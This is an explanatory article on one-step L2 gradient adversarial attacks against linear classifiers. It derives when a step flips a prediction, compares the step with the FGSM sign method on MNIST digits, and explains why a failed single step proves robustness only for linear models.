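# One-step L2 gradient attacks on linear classifiers: the direction of the attack and when a small step fails

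## Linear classifiers, the cross-entropy loss and the one-step attack

A one-step L2 gradient attack tries to make a machine-learning classifier err by moving an input a short, fixed distance in the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest. It is one of many adversarial attacks, which make small, deliberate changes to an input, such as an image, so that a trained model assigns it to the wrong class. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most of the literature concerns deep neural networks, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that the weakness comes from linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces, and it begins its explanation with linear models. When a linear classifier has only two classes, the attack moves the input straight towards the decision boundary and succeeds exactly when the step is longer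 than the input's distance to that boundary.

### Scores, boundaries and margins

A linear classifier works on a list of numbers x, the features of the input. For a greyscale image these are the brightness values of the pixels. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The result is the score:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here w is the weight vector, the list of all the weights. If the two classes have the labels +1 and −1, the classifier predicts +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. For example, with two features, w = (2, 1) and b = −4, the input (3, 1) has the score 2·3 + 1·1 − 4 = 3, so the classifier predicts +1. The input (1, 1) has the score −1, so the classifier predicts −1.

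The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches, here those with a score of zero. It is a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent, with more. The weight vector is always perpendicular to the boundary. If u and v are two points on the boundary, then w·u + b and w·v + b are both zero, and subtracting one from the other gives w·(u − v) = 0, so w is perpendicular to u − v. In the example, (2, 0) and (0, 4) both lie on the boundary. They differ by (2, −4), and 2·2 + 1·(−4) = 0.

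Movement parallel to the boundary therefore leaves the score alone, and the shortest way to the boundary runs along w. Purdue University's *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* uses this to find the boundary point closest to a given input. The distance to that point is the margin. For a correctly classified input with true label y,

d = y·s / ‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The input (3, 1), if its true label is +1, has a margin of 3/√5, or about 1.34, and the closest boundary point is (1.8, 0.4).

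Some papers use "margin" for the score, and others use it for the distance to the boundary. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) applies a "margin loss" to the label times the classifier's output, without dividing by the length of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues write of "good margin" where they mean confident predictions. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) divides by the L2 length of the weights, so its margin is a true distance. Rescaling the model changes the score but not the distance. In the example, doubling both w and b raises the score of (3, 1) from 3 to 6 but leaves the boundary in place and the distance at 1.34. The length of an attack is therefore comparable with the distance but not with the raw score.

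### From a score to a loss

Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, converts the score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model's probability for class +1 is σ(s), and its probability for class −1 is 1 − σ(s), which equals σ(−s). The probability of the true class y is therefore σ(y·s). An input on the boundary has a score of 0 and gets 50% for each class, while an input with a score of 3 gets about 95% for class +1.

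The cross-entropy loss, J, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class:

J(x, y) = −log σ(y·s) = log(1 + exp(−y·s))

Goodfellow and colleagues write the training objective of logistic regression in the right-hand form. For an input whose true class is +1, the loss is about 0.05 at a score of 3, about 0.69 on the boundary and about 3.05 at a score of −3. The loss is almost zero for a confident correct prediction and grows nearly in proportion to the magnitude of the score for a confident wrong one. It depends on the input only through y·s, and it rises whenever y·s falls.

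### The input gradient and what the attacker knows

A gradient is a list of slopes. Training uses the slopes of the loss J with respect to the weights, adjusting w and b to lower J while the training examples stay fixed. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input x to raise J. Chan (2020) makes this comparison in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, where training minimises J by finding a good w and the attack maximises it by "finding a nasty x".

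The attack needs the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), or g for short. It has one entry for every feature, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases with the others held fixed. If the entry for a pixel is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. If the entry is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss.

The attacker has to know the model to compute g exactly. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) defines a white-box attack as one that assumes complete knowledge of the target, including its parameter values, which for a linear classifier are w and b. Few real attackers know this much, but *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) defends the assumption as conservative, because a system that withstands such an attacker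 does not depend on keeping the model secret. The attacker in the formulas below also knows the true label y.

The goal is a flip, a change of prediction from the true class to any other class, which makes this an untargeted attack. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the two kinds of attack are the same. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) sometimes call an attack's output a "candidate adversarial image" because the classifier may still classify it correctly. They are typically interested only in misclassified images whose clean originals the model classified correctly.

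### Two measures of a small change

Whether a change is small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a vector. The L2 norm is the vector's ordinary length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For the vector (3, −4), the L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the L∞ norm is 4.

The attacker may add any perturbation whose norm is at most ε, the step size. With two features, the permitted perturbations fill a circle under the L2 norm and a square under the L∞ norm. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) uses this picture to compare the two. The square's corners are √2 times as far from the centre as the circle is. With n features the factor is √n, because a vector that changes each feature by ε has an L∞ norm of ε but an L2 norm of ε√n. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels the factor is 28, so a step size means little unless its norm is given.

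There are reasons to choose either L∞ or L2. Goodfellow and colleagues based their choice of L∞ on the precision of digital images, which often store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not respond to a change that is below this precision in every pixel, and L∞ captures this condition because it limits the change to each feature separately. Bhagoji and colleagues thought that a constant change per pixel also models perception better. They used an L2 version for part of their work because they wanted to compare it with an attack on linear support vector machines that used L2 distance. L2 also has a geometric advantage for a linear classifier because it measures the step in the same units as the margin.

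### One problem with two solutions

Ideally the attacker would choose the perturbation δ that makes J(x + δ, y) as large as possible while keeping the norm of δ within ε. For a neural network this is hard because the loss is a complicated curved function of the input. *Parseval Networks* (2017) credits Shaham and colleagues (2015) with simplifying the problem for a whole family of norms by replacing the loss near x with its linear approximation.

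J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ

The attacker cannot change J(x, y), so what remains is to maximise g·δ within the norm limit. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, give the solution for a general p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values raised to the power p. Entry by entry, it is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖ᵣ)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/r = 1

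The L∞ norm is the limit as p grows without bound. The exponent shrinks to zero, the sizes of the gradient entries drop out and only their signs remain. This is the sign step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Setting p = 2 makes the exponent 1 and gives the L2 step:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

An L∞ limit caps the change to each feature separately, so the attacker can change every feature by the full ε, upwards where the gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative. An L2 limit caps the combined length of the changes, so a large change to one feature leaves less room for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points the same way as g, so the best change of a fixed length follows the gradient itself.

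Suppose g = (3, −4) and ε = 1. The L2 step adds (0.6, −0.8) and raises the linearised loss by 5. The sign step adds (1, −1) and raises it by 7, but the L2 length of that perturbation is about 1.41. Scaled to length 1, it raises the linearised loss by only 4.95. The difference is small because the two entries of g have similar magnitude. With g = (10, 1), the L2 step raises the linearised loss by 10.05, and the sign step scaled to the same length raises it by 7.78.

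Some researchers have preferred the L2 step on principle. Lyu and colleagues found the penalty that the sign step implies in training "unnatural" because it does not treat all directions alike, and *Adversarial Ladder Networks* (2016) objects that taking signs turns the perturbation away from the gradient. These arguments are about how to train networks, and the sign step is still the best solution under its own L∞ limit. Neither step searches for the smallest perturbation that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes this point about the sign method, which was designed for speed. The point also applies to the L2 step, which always has length ε, even when a shorter one would work.

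With logistic regression, the linear approximation does not weaken the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the L∞ limit. The L2 step is likewise exactly the most damaging within the L2 limit, because the loss depends on the input only through the score, which is linear in the input.

### The names of the two steps

Goodfellow and colleagues named the sign step the "fast gradient sign method", which was soon shortened to FGSM. They also briefly mentioned "addition of the scaled gradient" as an alternative for training, but did not name it. The following year, Lyu and colleagues wrote out the L2 formula as part of a training method they called "standard gradient regularization".

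Researchers gave the L2 step several names in quick succession when they used it as an attack. Kurakin and colleagues listed it as "Fast grad. L₂" and credited Takeru Miyato and colleagues with advocating it, as do Akhtar and Mian in their survey. In the same month, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used "fast gradient" for movement along the gradient and "fast gradient sign" for movement along its signs. Bhagoji and colleagues also used "Fast Gradient" and presented the attack as their own modification of the sign method, although the formula was at least two years old by then. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) called it the "fast gradient method", or FGM.

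The name "Fast Gradient Method" (FGM) is common in software, but its meaning varies between libraries. In Foolbox, a library of attacks, FGM is the L2 step and FGSM is the sign step. According to the documentation of the *attacks module* in CleverHans, another library, its version extends the original attack to other norms "and is therefore called the Fast Gradient Method". The default norm is still L∞, so a user who runs it without changing the settings gets the sign step.

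"FGSM in its L2 form" is a loose name, because the S stands for "sign" and the L2 step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries instead of taking their signs. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains this, but the loose usage is widespread. Chan has a slide on "ℓ∞ and ℓ2 FGSM", and *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) prints the L2 formula under the heading of the sign method, as an easy extension of it. *Adversarial Ladder Networks* makes the opposite mistake, calling the sign form "the fast gradient method".

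Differences in the formula matter more than differences in the name. *Parseval Networks* gives the L2 case as x + ε·g, without dividing by the length of g, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a "Fast Gradient Value" method that adds the raw gradient. The direction is the same as that of the L2 step, but the distance also depends on how steep the loss is at x. Where the model is confident and correct, the loss is nearly flat, so the input barely moves. The attacker can compare ε directly with the margin only if g is divided by ‖g‖₂, which makes ε the distance moved.

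## One point and two classes: deriving the step and the condition for success

With two classes, an attacker can work out the L2 step for logistic regression by hand. For example, a classifier with two features might have the weight vector w = (3, 4), whose length is 5, and the constant b = −5. The input x = (3, 2) has the true label y = +1 and the score 3·3 + 4·2 − 5 = 12, so the classifier predicts +1 with a probability of 99.9994%. The margin of x is d = 12/5 = 2.4.

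### The direction of the gradient

The loss is J = log(1 + exp(−y·s)). Write u for −y·s, so that J = log(1 + eᵘ). The slope of J with respect to u is eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ), which is the sigmoid σ(u). Since s = w·x + b, the gradient of u with respect to the input is −y·w. The chain rule multiplies the two:

g = ∇ₓJ = −y · σ(−y·s) · w

*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026), a paper on protecting training data, contains the same calculation for the gradient with respect to the weights. The last factor there is the input x instead of w, because w·x is symmetric in w and x.

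The only part of g that depends on the input is σ(−y·s), the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. This number is always positive, so it affects the length of the gradient but not its direction. The length is σ(−y·s)·‖w‖₂, and dividing by it leaves

g / ‖g‖₂ = −y · w / ‖w‖₂

In the example, σ(−12) is about 0.000006 and the gradient is about (−0.000018, −0.000025), which normalises to (−0.6, −0.8). Every other input with the label +1 has the same normalised gradient, regardless of its distance from the boundary or which side it is on. For inputs with the label −1, the normalised gradient is (0.6, 0.8).

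The label is easy to leave out of this formula. Goodfellow and colleagues write that the sign of the gradient for logistic regression "is just −sign(w)", which holds only for inputs labelled +1. In the example, the origin, (0, 0), has a score of −5. If its true label is −1, a step of length 1 along −w lowers the score to −10 and makes the correct prediction more confident. The general formula for the sign step includes the label, through J(x, y), so the error affects only the logistic regression case and the training objective that Goodfellow and colleagues build on it.

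Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) noticed the omission and restored the label in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, but they give the gradient as −y·w, without the factor σ(−y·s). Omitting this factor doesn't change the L2 step or the sign step, because the factor is positive and so affects neither the gradient's direction nor the signs of its entries. Omitting it would matter for an attack that adds the raw gradient, since in the example −y·w has length 5, about 163,000 times the length of the true gradient.

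### When the prediction flips

The L2 step moves the input to x′ = x − ε·y·w/‖w‖₂. Because w·w is the square of ‖w‖₂, the new score is s′ = s − ε·y·‖w‖₂. Multiplying by y, which is +1 or −1, gives

y·s′ = y·s − ε‖w‖₂ = ‖w‖₂ · (d − ε)

Galloway and colleagues derive the same expression and describe the step as a shift of the data relative to the loss. The step moves every correctly classified point, in either class, toward the boundary by ε. The sign of y·s′ is the sign of d − ε, so the prediction flips exactly when ε is greater than d. An input the model already misclassifies moves further into the wrong class, which does not count as a flip.

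For the example, the calculation gives these results:

| Step size ε | Attacked point | Score | Probability of +1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | 12 | 99.9994% | 0.000006 |
| 1 | (2.4, 1.2) | 7 | 99.91% | 0.0009 |
| 2.4 | (1.56, 0.08) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3 | (1.2, −0.4) | −3 | 4.7% | 3.05 |
| 4.8 | (0.12, −1.84) | −12 | 0.0006% | 12.0 |

At ε = 1, the attack multiplies the loss by about 148 but still fails. For a confident correct prediction, the loss is close to exp(−y·s), so lowering the score by 5 multiplies the loss by about e⁵, or 148. But the original loss was so small that the model still gives the true class a probability of 99.91%. A large relative rise in the loss is therefore poor evidence that an attack has worked or even come close.

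At ε = 2.4 the point lies on the boundary, where the score is zero, so its class is a matter of convention. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, assign boundary points to both classes. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use a strict inequality in one condition for a flip and allow equality in another. The strict condition, ε > d, is safer, because the success of an attack that stops on the boundary depends on how the software breaks ties.

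In practice, attackers step slightly past the boundary. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02 to do this (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). In *Min-Distance Attacks*, Chan (2020) likewise advises students to aim for the boundary and then add a little. In the example, lengthening the step from 2.4 to 2.448 changes the score to −0.24, and the model then gives the wrong class a probability of 56%.

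An input that is only barely misclassified, like this one, is a weak adversarial example. Tanay and Griffin therefore preferred to study the input's mirror image, which lies at the same distance from the boundary on the other side. Reaching it takes a step of 2d, or 4.8 in the example. The score changes from 12 to −12, so the model is as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one.

### Why no other perturbation of the same length does better

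Let δ be any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε. The attacked score, multiplied by the label, is

y·(w·(x + δ) + b) = y·s + y·(w·δ) ≥ y·s − ‖w‖₂·‖δ‖₂ ≥ y·s − ε‖w‖₂

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because δ has length at most ε. The L2 step achieves the right-hand side. Both inequalities are equalities only if δ has length ε and points along −y·w, so no other permitted perturbation lowers the score as much. Chan gives this proof for an attacker who wants a lower score.

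The L2 step therefore also raises the loss the most, even though the linear approximation of the loss is very inaccurate here. At ε = 1, the approximation predicts that the loss will rise to 6 times its original value, but it actually rises to 148 times that value. The approximation still gives the right direction because the gradient of the loss points in the same direction everywhere.

Sabelli (2026) states in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* that perturbations of length up to ε can change the score by any amount from −ε‖w‖₂ to +ε‖w‖₂, but no more. Even in hundreds of dimensions, the attacker's choice of perturbation affects the prediction only through one number, the change in score. In the example, every point within a distance of 1 from (3, 2) has a score between 7 and 17, so the classifier predicts +1 for all of them.

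A failed L2 step therefore proves robustness. If the exact step of length ε leaves the prediction unchanged, no L2 perturbation of that length or less can cross the boundary. The step must be exact because a computer can round a very small gradient to zero and then not move the input. The proof also assumes two classes, since with more than two the step may head toward a boundary that is not the nearest.

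The guarantee holds only for the norm in which the attacker measured the step. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reviews the L∞ version, in which the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, that sum is 7. An L2 step of length 2 leaves the score at 2 and fails, but an L∞ limit of 2 lets the attacker subtract 2 from both features, which lowers the score to −2. The two results are compatible because the perturbation (−2, −2) has an L2 length of about 2.83, which is more than the margin.

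### Steps in other directions

An attacker may not know w exactly, or may be unable to change some features. Suppose that the perturbation has length ε but makes an angle θ with the best direction, −y·w. Then y·(w·δ) = −ε‖w‖₂·cos θ, and the prediction flips exactly when

ε · cos θ > d

Only the part of the perturbation that points straight towards the boundary brings the input closer to it. When the angle θ between the perturbation and that direction is 60°, the cosine is 0.5, so the step has to be more than twice the margin, or more than 4.8 in the example. At 90° the input moves parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A longer step can be further off in direction and still cross the boundary. With ε = 3, cos θ has to exceed 0.8, so the direction can be off by nearly 37°.

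Random noise is a poor attack for the same reason. In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√n in size. On a 784-pixel image, a random step would typically have to be about 28 times as long as the margin to reach the boundary, and half of all random directions lead away from it. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured distances to the boundary in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), using a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The boundary was closest in adversarial directions, further away towards the nearest image of another class, and furthest in random directions.

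High dimension also gives the attacker more directions to choose from. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions whose cosine with the gradient is at least α is 1/α², rounded down, or n if that is smaller. For a linear classifier, a step can reach the boundary if its cosine with the best direction is at least d/ε, so setting α to d/ε gives (ε/d)² perpendicular directions. On an image of 784 pixels, a step five times as long as the margin can reach the boundary in 25 perpendicular directions. Tramèr and colleagues used this result as an approximation on a neural network trained on MNIST and found an average of 44 successful perpendicular perturbations per image, each of length at most 5.

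The L2 step may carry an input across the true boundary between the classes as well as the model's, in which case the new prediction could be correct for the altered input. Vilucchio and colleagues assume the true classes also follow a linear rule, and call an attack "consistent" if it leaves the true score unchanged. The perturbation then has to be perpendicular to the true weights. If the true class in the example depended on the first feature alone, a consistent attack could change only the second. The best such direction, (0, −1), has a cosine of 0.8 with the L2 step, so by the angle rule the attack needs a length greater than 3 instead of 2.4. The better the model's weights align with the true ones, the longer a consistent attack has to be to flip the prediction, and with perfect alignment none can. The ordinary flip condition counts any change from the original label as a success, even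 if the new label is correct for the altered input.

### One step or many

For a linear classifier with two classes, taking many small steps has the same effect as taking one step of the same total length. Researchers usually attack neural networks with many small steps because the gradient can change from point to point, but here the normalised gradient is −y·w/‖w‖₂ everywhere, so k steps of length ε/k add up to one step of length ε. Three steps of length 1 take the example from (3, 2) to (1.2, −0.4), as does a single step of length 3. The three steps pass through (2.4, 1.2) and (1.8, 0.4), and the score falls from 12 to 7, then 2, then −3.

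*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) expresses this in terms of subspaces by noting that the gradients of a linear classifier's score at all inputs span only the line along w. A second gradient therefore gives the attacker no new information. DeepFool, which normally takes several iterations, reaches the boundary of a linear classifier in one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the perturbation as −s·w/‖w‖₂², which for the example is (−1.44, −1.92), with a length of 2.4.

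The equivalence requires the attacker to keep the same label throughout. An attacker who does not know the true label might use the model's prediction instead, which works if the original prediction was correct. But if the attacker updates the label to the model's new prediction after each step, the direction reverses once the input crosses the boundary, and the next step moves the input back.

### Confidence is not distance

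Multiplying both w and b by 10 changes the weight vector to (30, 40), the constant to −50 and the score of (3, 2) from 12 to 120. The model's probability for the wrong class falls from about 6 in a million to about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The length of the weight vector also rises tenfold, from 5 to 50, so the margin is still 120/50 = 2.4. A step of length 3 still flips the prediction, taking the score to −30. Dividing w and b by 10 instead lowers the model's confidence to 77% and also leaves the margin at 2.4.

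Tanay and Griffin point out that rescaling the weights leaves the number of errors unchanged but strongly affects the logistic loss. The length of w therefore influences which boundary the model learns during training, but once the boundary is fixed, the length has no effect on which steps succeed. A confidence of 99.9994% alone does not determine how far an attacker has to move the input.

Tanay and Griffin also used distance to dispute the explanation of adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that many tiny changes to the features add up to a large change in the score. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, a sign step changes the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of features n. Tanay and Griffin replied that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension. In their two-dimensional toy problem, infinitely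 many lines separate the classes perfectly. Some of these lines pass far from the data, and others are tilted so much that they almost touch it.

The flip condition ε > d does not depend on n, which supports Tanay and Griffin's argument for L2 attacks. A higher dimension can increase the change in the score, but it may also increase the score itself, and whether the class flips depends only on their ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is stronger under the L∞ limit they used, where the L2 length of the step grows with √n, so extra features let the attacker move the point farther.

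### Why failure proves nothing on a neural network

A neural network's score bends as the input moves, so the gradient at x describes only the immediate surroundings. Consider a tiny network with one feature and the score

f(x) = 1 − 0.1x − 2·max(0, −x − 0.1)

At x = 0 the score is 1 and the slope is −0.1, so for an input labelled +1 the gradient step moves to the right. With ε = 1 it reaches x = 1, where the score is still positive at 0.9, and the attack fails. A step of the same length to the left reaches x = −1, where the score is −0.7, and flips the prediction. The steep part of the function begins to the left of zero, at x = −0.1, so it does not affect the gradient at zero.

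To prove robustness, Raghunathan and colleagues bound the attacker's gain by ε times the largest gradient norm anywhere in the permitted region, with the norm chosen to match the limit on the attack. A linear classifier's score has the same gradient throughout the region, so measuring it once is enough. For a network, finding the largest norm is generally intractable, so they used a computable upper bound for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, they trained a network with an error of 4.2% on clean images and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its error above 35%.

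With two classes and a linear model, the predicted class of any correctly classified input changes once ε exceeds d. On a network, a longer step does not always make a failed attack succeed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the sign step could not make their networks misclassify every image, even with a very large ε.

Training can make the gradient even less informative, which is called gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) examined Inception v3, a large image classifier, after it had been trained on attacked images. At the larger step sizes, a search for adversarial directions aligned with the gradient found none for about 80% of the points. For most of the remaining points, it found at least 90 such directions, all perpendicular to each other. Someone who tested the model with a single gradient step could mistake the 80% for robust points.

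More recent work shows that the one-step test can abruptly become misleading. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks loses its resistance to multi-step attacks within a few epochs, or passes through the training data, while its resistance to the one-step attack rises. In one case reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the share of validation images that withstood a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, though the network still withstood the one-step sign attack used in training. This gap cannot arise on a two-class linear classifier under an L2 limit, because ten exact L2 steps end at the same point as one step of the same total length.

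## Handwritten 3s and 7s: the L2 step compared with the sign step

In the best-known example of a one-step attack on a linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, whose images have 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images after a sign step of 0.25.

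The step changes each pixel by a quarter of the full range, which is large for an attack that is meant to be small. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each MNIST pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate a change of 0.25 in either direction. People can still read the digits easily.

A sign step lowers y·s by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. It therefore flips the prediction when ε is greater than y·s/‖w‖₁, which is the distance to the boundary in the L∞ norm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that the distance in any norm is the score divided by the dual norm of w. The dual of L∞ is the sum of absolute values, and L2 is its own dual. The 99% result means the boundary lay within 0.25 per pixel of almost every image the classifier had got right, but it doesn't directly give the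 L2 distance.

### Converting one step size into the other

A sign step of 0.25 that changes all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 0.25 × √784 = 7. An L2 step with the same ε is 1/28 as long. The sign step is shorter than 7 if some weights are zero, because the sign of zero is zero and those pixels don't change.

An L2 step of length 7 is at least as strong as the sign step of 0.25 on every image, if the pixels may take any value. The L2 step lowers y·s by 7‖w‖₂ and the sign step lowers it by 0.25‖w‖₁. Since ‖w‖₁ is the dot product of w and sign(w), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

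0.25‖w‖₁ = 0.25 · w·sign(w) ≤ 0.25 · ‖w‖₂ · √784 = 7‖w‖₂

The L2 step therefore flips every image that the sign step flips. Images that the classifier already got wrong stay wrong under both steps. On Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier, an L2 step of 7 would have produced an error of at least 99%.

At the same L2 length, the two steps are equally strong only when all the weights have the same magnitude. Otherwise a shorter L2 step, of length ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, matches the sign step. With the weight vector (3, 4) from the earlier example, a sign step of 1 and an L2 step of 1.4 both lower the score by 7. For a sign step of 0.25 on a digit, the matching L2 length ranges from 0.25, if a single pixel has all the weight, to 7, if all the pixels have weights of equal magnitude.

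Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attacked 3s and 7s with an L2 step. They preferred the L2 norm because how visible a change is depends partly on how many pixels change, whereas the L∞ norm assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to an equal change in every pixel. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which is trained differently from logistic regression but also predicts from a weighted sum. It misclassified 2.7% of clean test images, and an L2 step of 4.6 raised the error to 99%. That step is about a third shorter than 7, but the comparison is rough because the classifiers differ.

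Tanay and Griffin then enlarged the images to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a new classifier. It had the same clean error, but the attack needed a length of 31 to reach 99%. The longer step was no more visible, because a length of 31 spread evenly over 40,000 pixels is about 0.16 per pixel, the same as 4.6 spread over 784. Dividing an L2 length by the square root of the number of pixels therefore makes attacks on images of different sizes comparable.

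Comparing different attacks at the same ε can be misleading. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) attacked a small neural network trained on MNIST. The sign step lowered its accuracy by 23.2 percentage points. A step along the gradient, scaled so that the most-changed pixel moved by the same ε, lowered it by only 5.5 points. Both steps meet the same L∞ limit, but the scaled gradient changes most pixels by much less than the limit allows. On a two-class linear classifier, an L2 step with the same ε would be weaker than the scaled gradient step, or at best equal to it, because the L2 length of a gradient is never less than its largest entry. Ismalej and colleagues concluded that attacks with the same ε are not equally difficult tests, and suggested matching attacks by the size of the perturbation they actually apply.

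### The cost of taking signs

By the angle rule, a step in another direction has to be longer than the margin by a factor of 1/cos θ. For the sign step, θ is the angle between w and sign(w), and its cosine is

cos θ = ‖w‖₁ / (√n · ‖w‖₂)

This cosine is the average absolute weight divided by the root-mean-square weight. If the weights are drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero, it approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, as n grows. The sign step must then be about 1.25 times as long as the L2 step to have the same effect. On a digit, an L2 step of length about 5.6 matches a sign step of 0.25 per pixel.

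*The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) derives the corresponding angle, about 37°, to explain why networks still work when every weight is reduced to +1 or −1. Anderson and Berg also measured the angle in an image classifier trained this way. In the higher layers, the angles were slightly larger than predicted. Only the first layer, which works directly on pixels, had weights that were clearly not Gaussian. A linear classifier also works directly on pixels, so 0.80 is only a rough guide for it.

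The cosine falls when a few weights are much larger than the rest. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) proves the general formula for independent weights drawn from any single distribution. By that formula, the cosine is about 0.71 and the factor is 1.41 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. If half the pixels have tiny but nonzero weights and the other half have Gaussian weights, the cosine is about 0.56 and the factor is 1.77, because half of the sign step's squared length comes from the pixels with tiny weights, which barely affect the score.

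### The cost of a random direction

A random direction is far worse. By the angle rule, a random step on a digit typically has to be about 28 times as long as the margin, and even then only about 16% of random directions flip the prediction. Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.25 at each pixel has an L2 length of 7, the same as the sign step, but it typically changes the score by only 0.25‖w‖₂, as much as an L2 step of length 0.25.

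Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared random noise with the best attack direction for a linear support vector machine trained on 4s and 5s, using images scaled to an L2 length of 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08. The longest random noise that flipped the prediction in no more than 1% of directions had an average length of 0.97, about 12 times the average distance to the boundary. The Gaussian approximation predicts this ratio. The 1% of random directions closest to the best direction have a cosine of at least 2.33/28 with it, and at that minimum cosine, noise must be 28/2.33, or about 12, times as long as a step in the best direction to reach the boundary.

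An attacker with some choice among random directions does better. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who finds the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. That perturbation must be about √(n/m) times as long as the margin, so a subspace with 1% of the dimensions reduces the factor to about 10, whatever the size of the image.

For a digit with a margin of 4, these factors give the following lengths:

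| Direction of the step | L2 length needed | Average change per pixel (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient (L2 step) | 4 | 0.14 |
| Signs of the gradient, Gaussian weights | 5 | 0.18 |
| Best direction in a random 8-dimensional subspace | about 40 | 1.4 |
| A typical random direction | about 112 | 4 |

The last two steps are impossible on real images, because no pixel can change by more than 1.

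### The same attack on a different classifier

The 99% error depended heavily on how Goodfellow and colleagues had trained their classifier. Galloway and colleagues revisited the experiment in 2018, starting with weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7. Without further training, this classifier had an error of about 60% after the same sign step, though it misclassified about 5.2% of clean images.

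They then trained it for 10,000 steps with L2 weight decay, a penalty on the length of the weight vector. The error on clean images fell to 4%, and the error after a sign step of 0.25 was 59%. These rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the 2014 classifier's on clean images and 40 points lower under attack, which Galloway and colleagues considered a good trade.

Classifiers that started from random weights instead of the class averages, and trained for longer under a much stronger penalty, also reached a clean error of about 4%. Their error after the sign step was 64% with L2 weight decay and 43% with L1 weight decay, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. L1's advantage makes sense because this sum determines how far a sign step lowers the score. An extreme L1 penalty lowered the error to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues warned against judging a classifier by one attack.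 An attacker could reduce the accuracy of a classifier with a strong L1 penalty to chance by setting a few pixels to 1 where the weights were most extreme.

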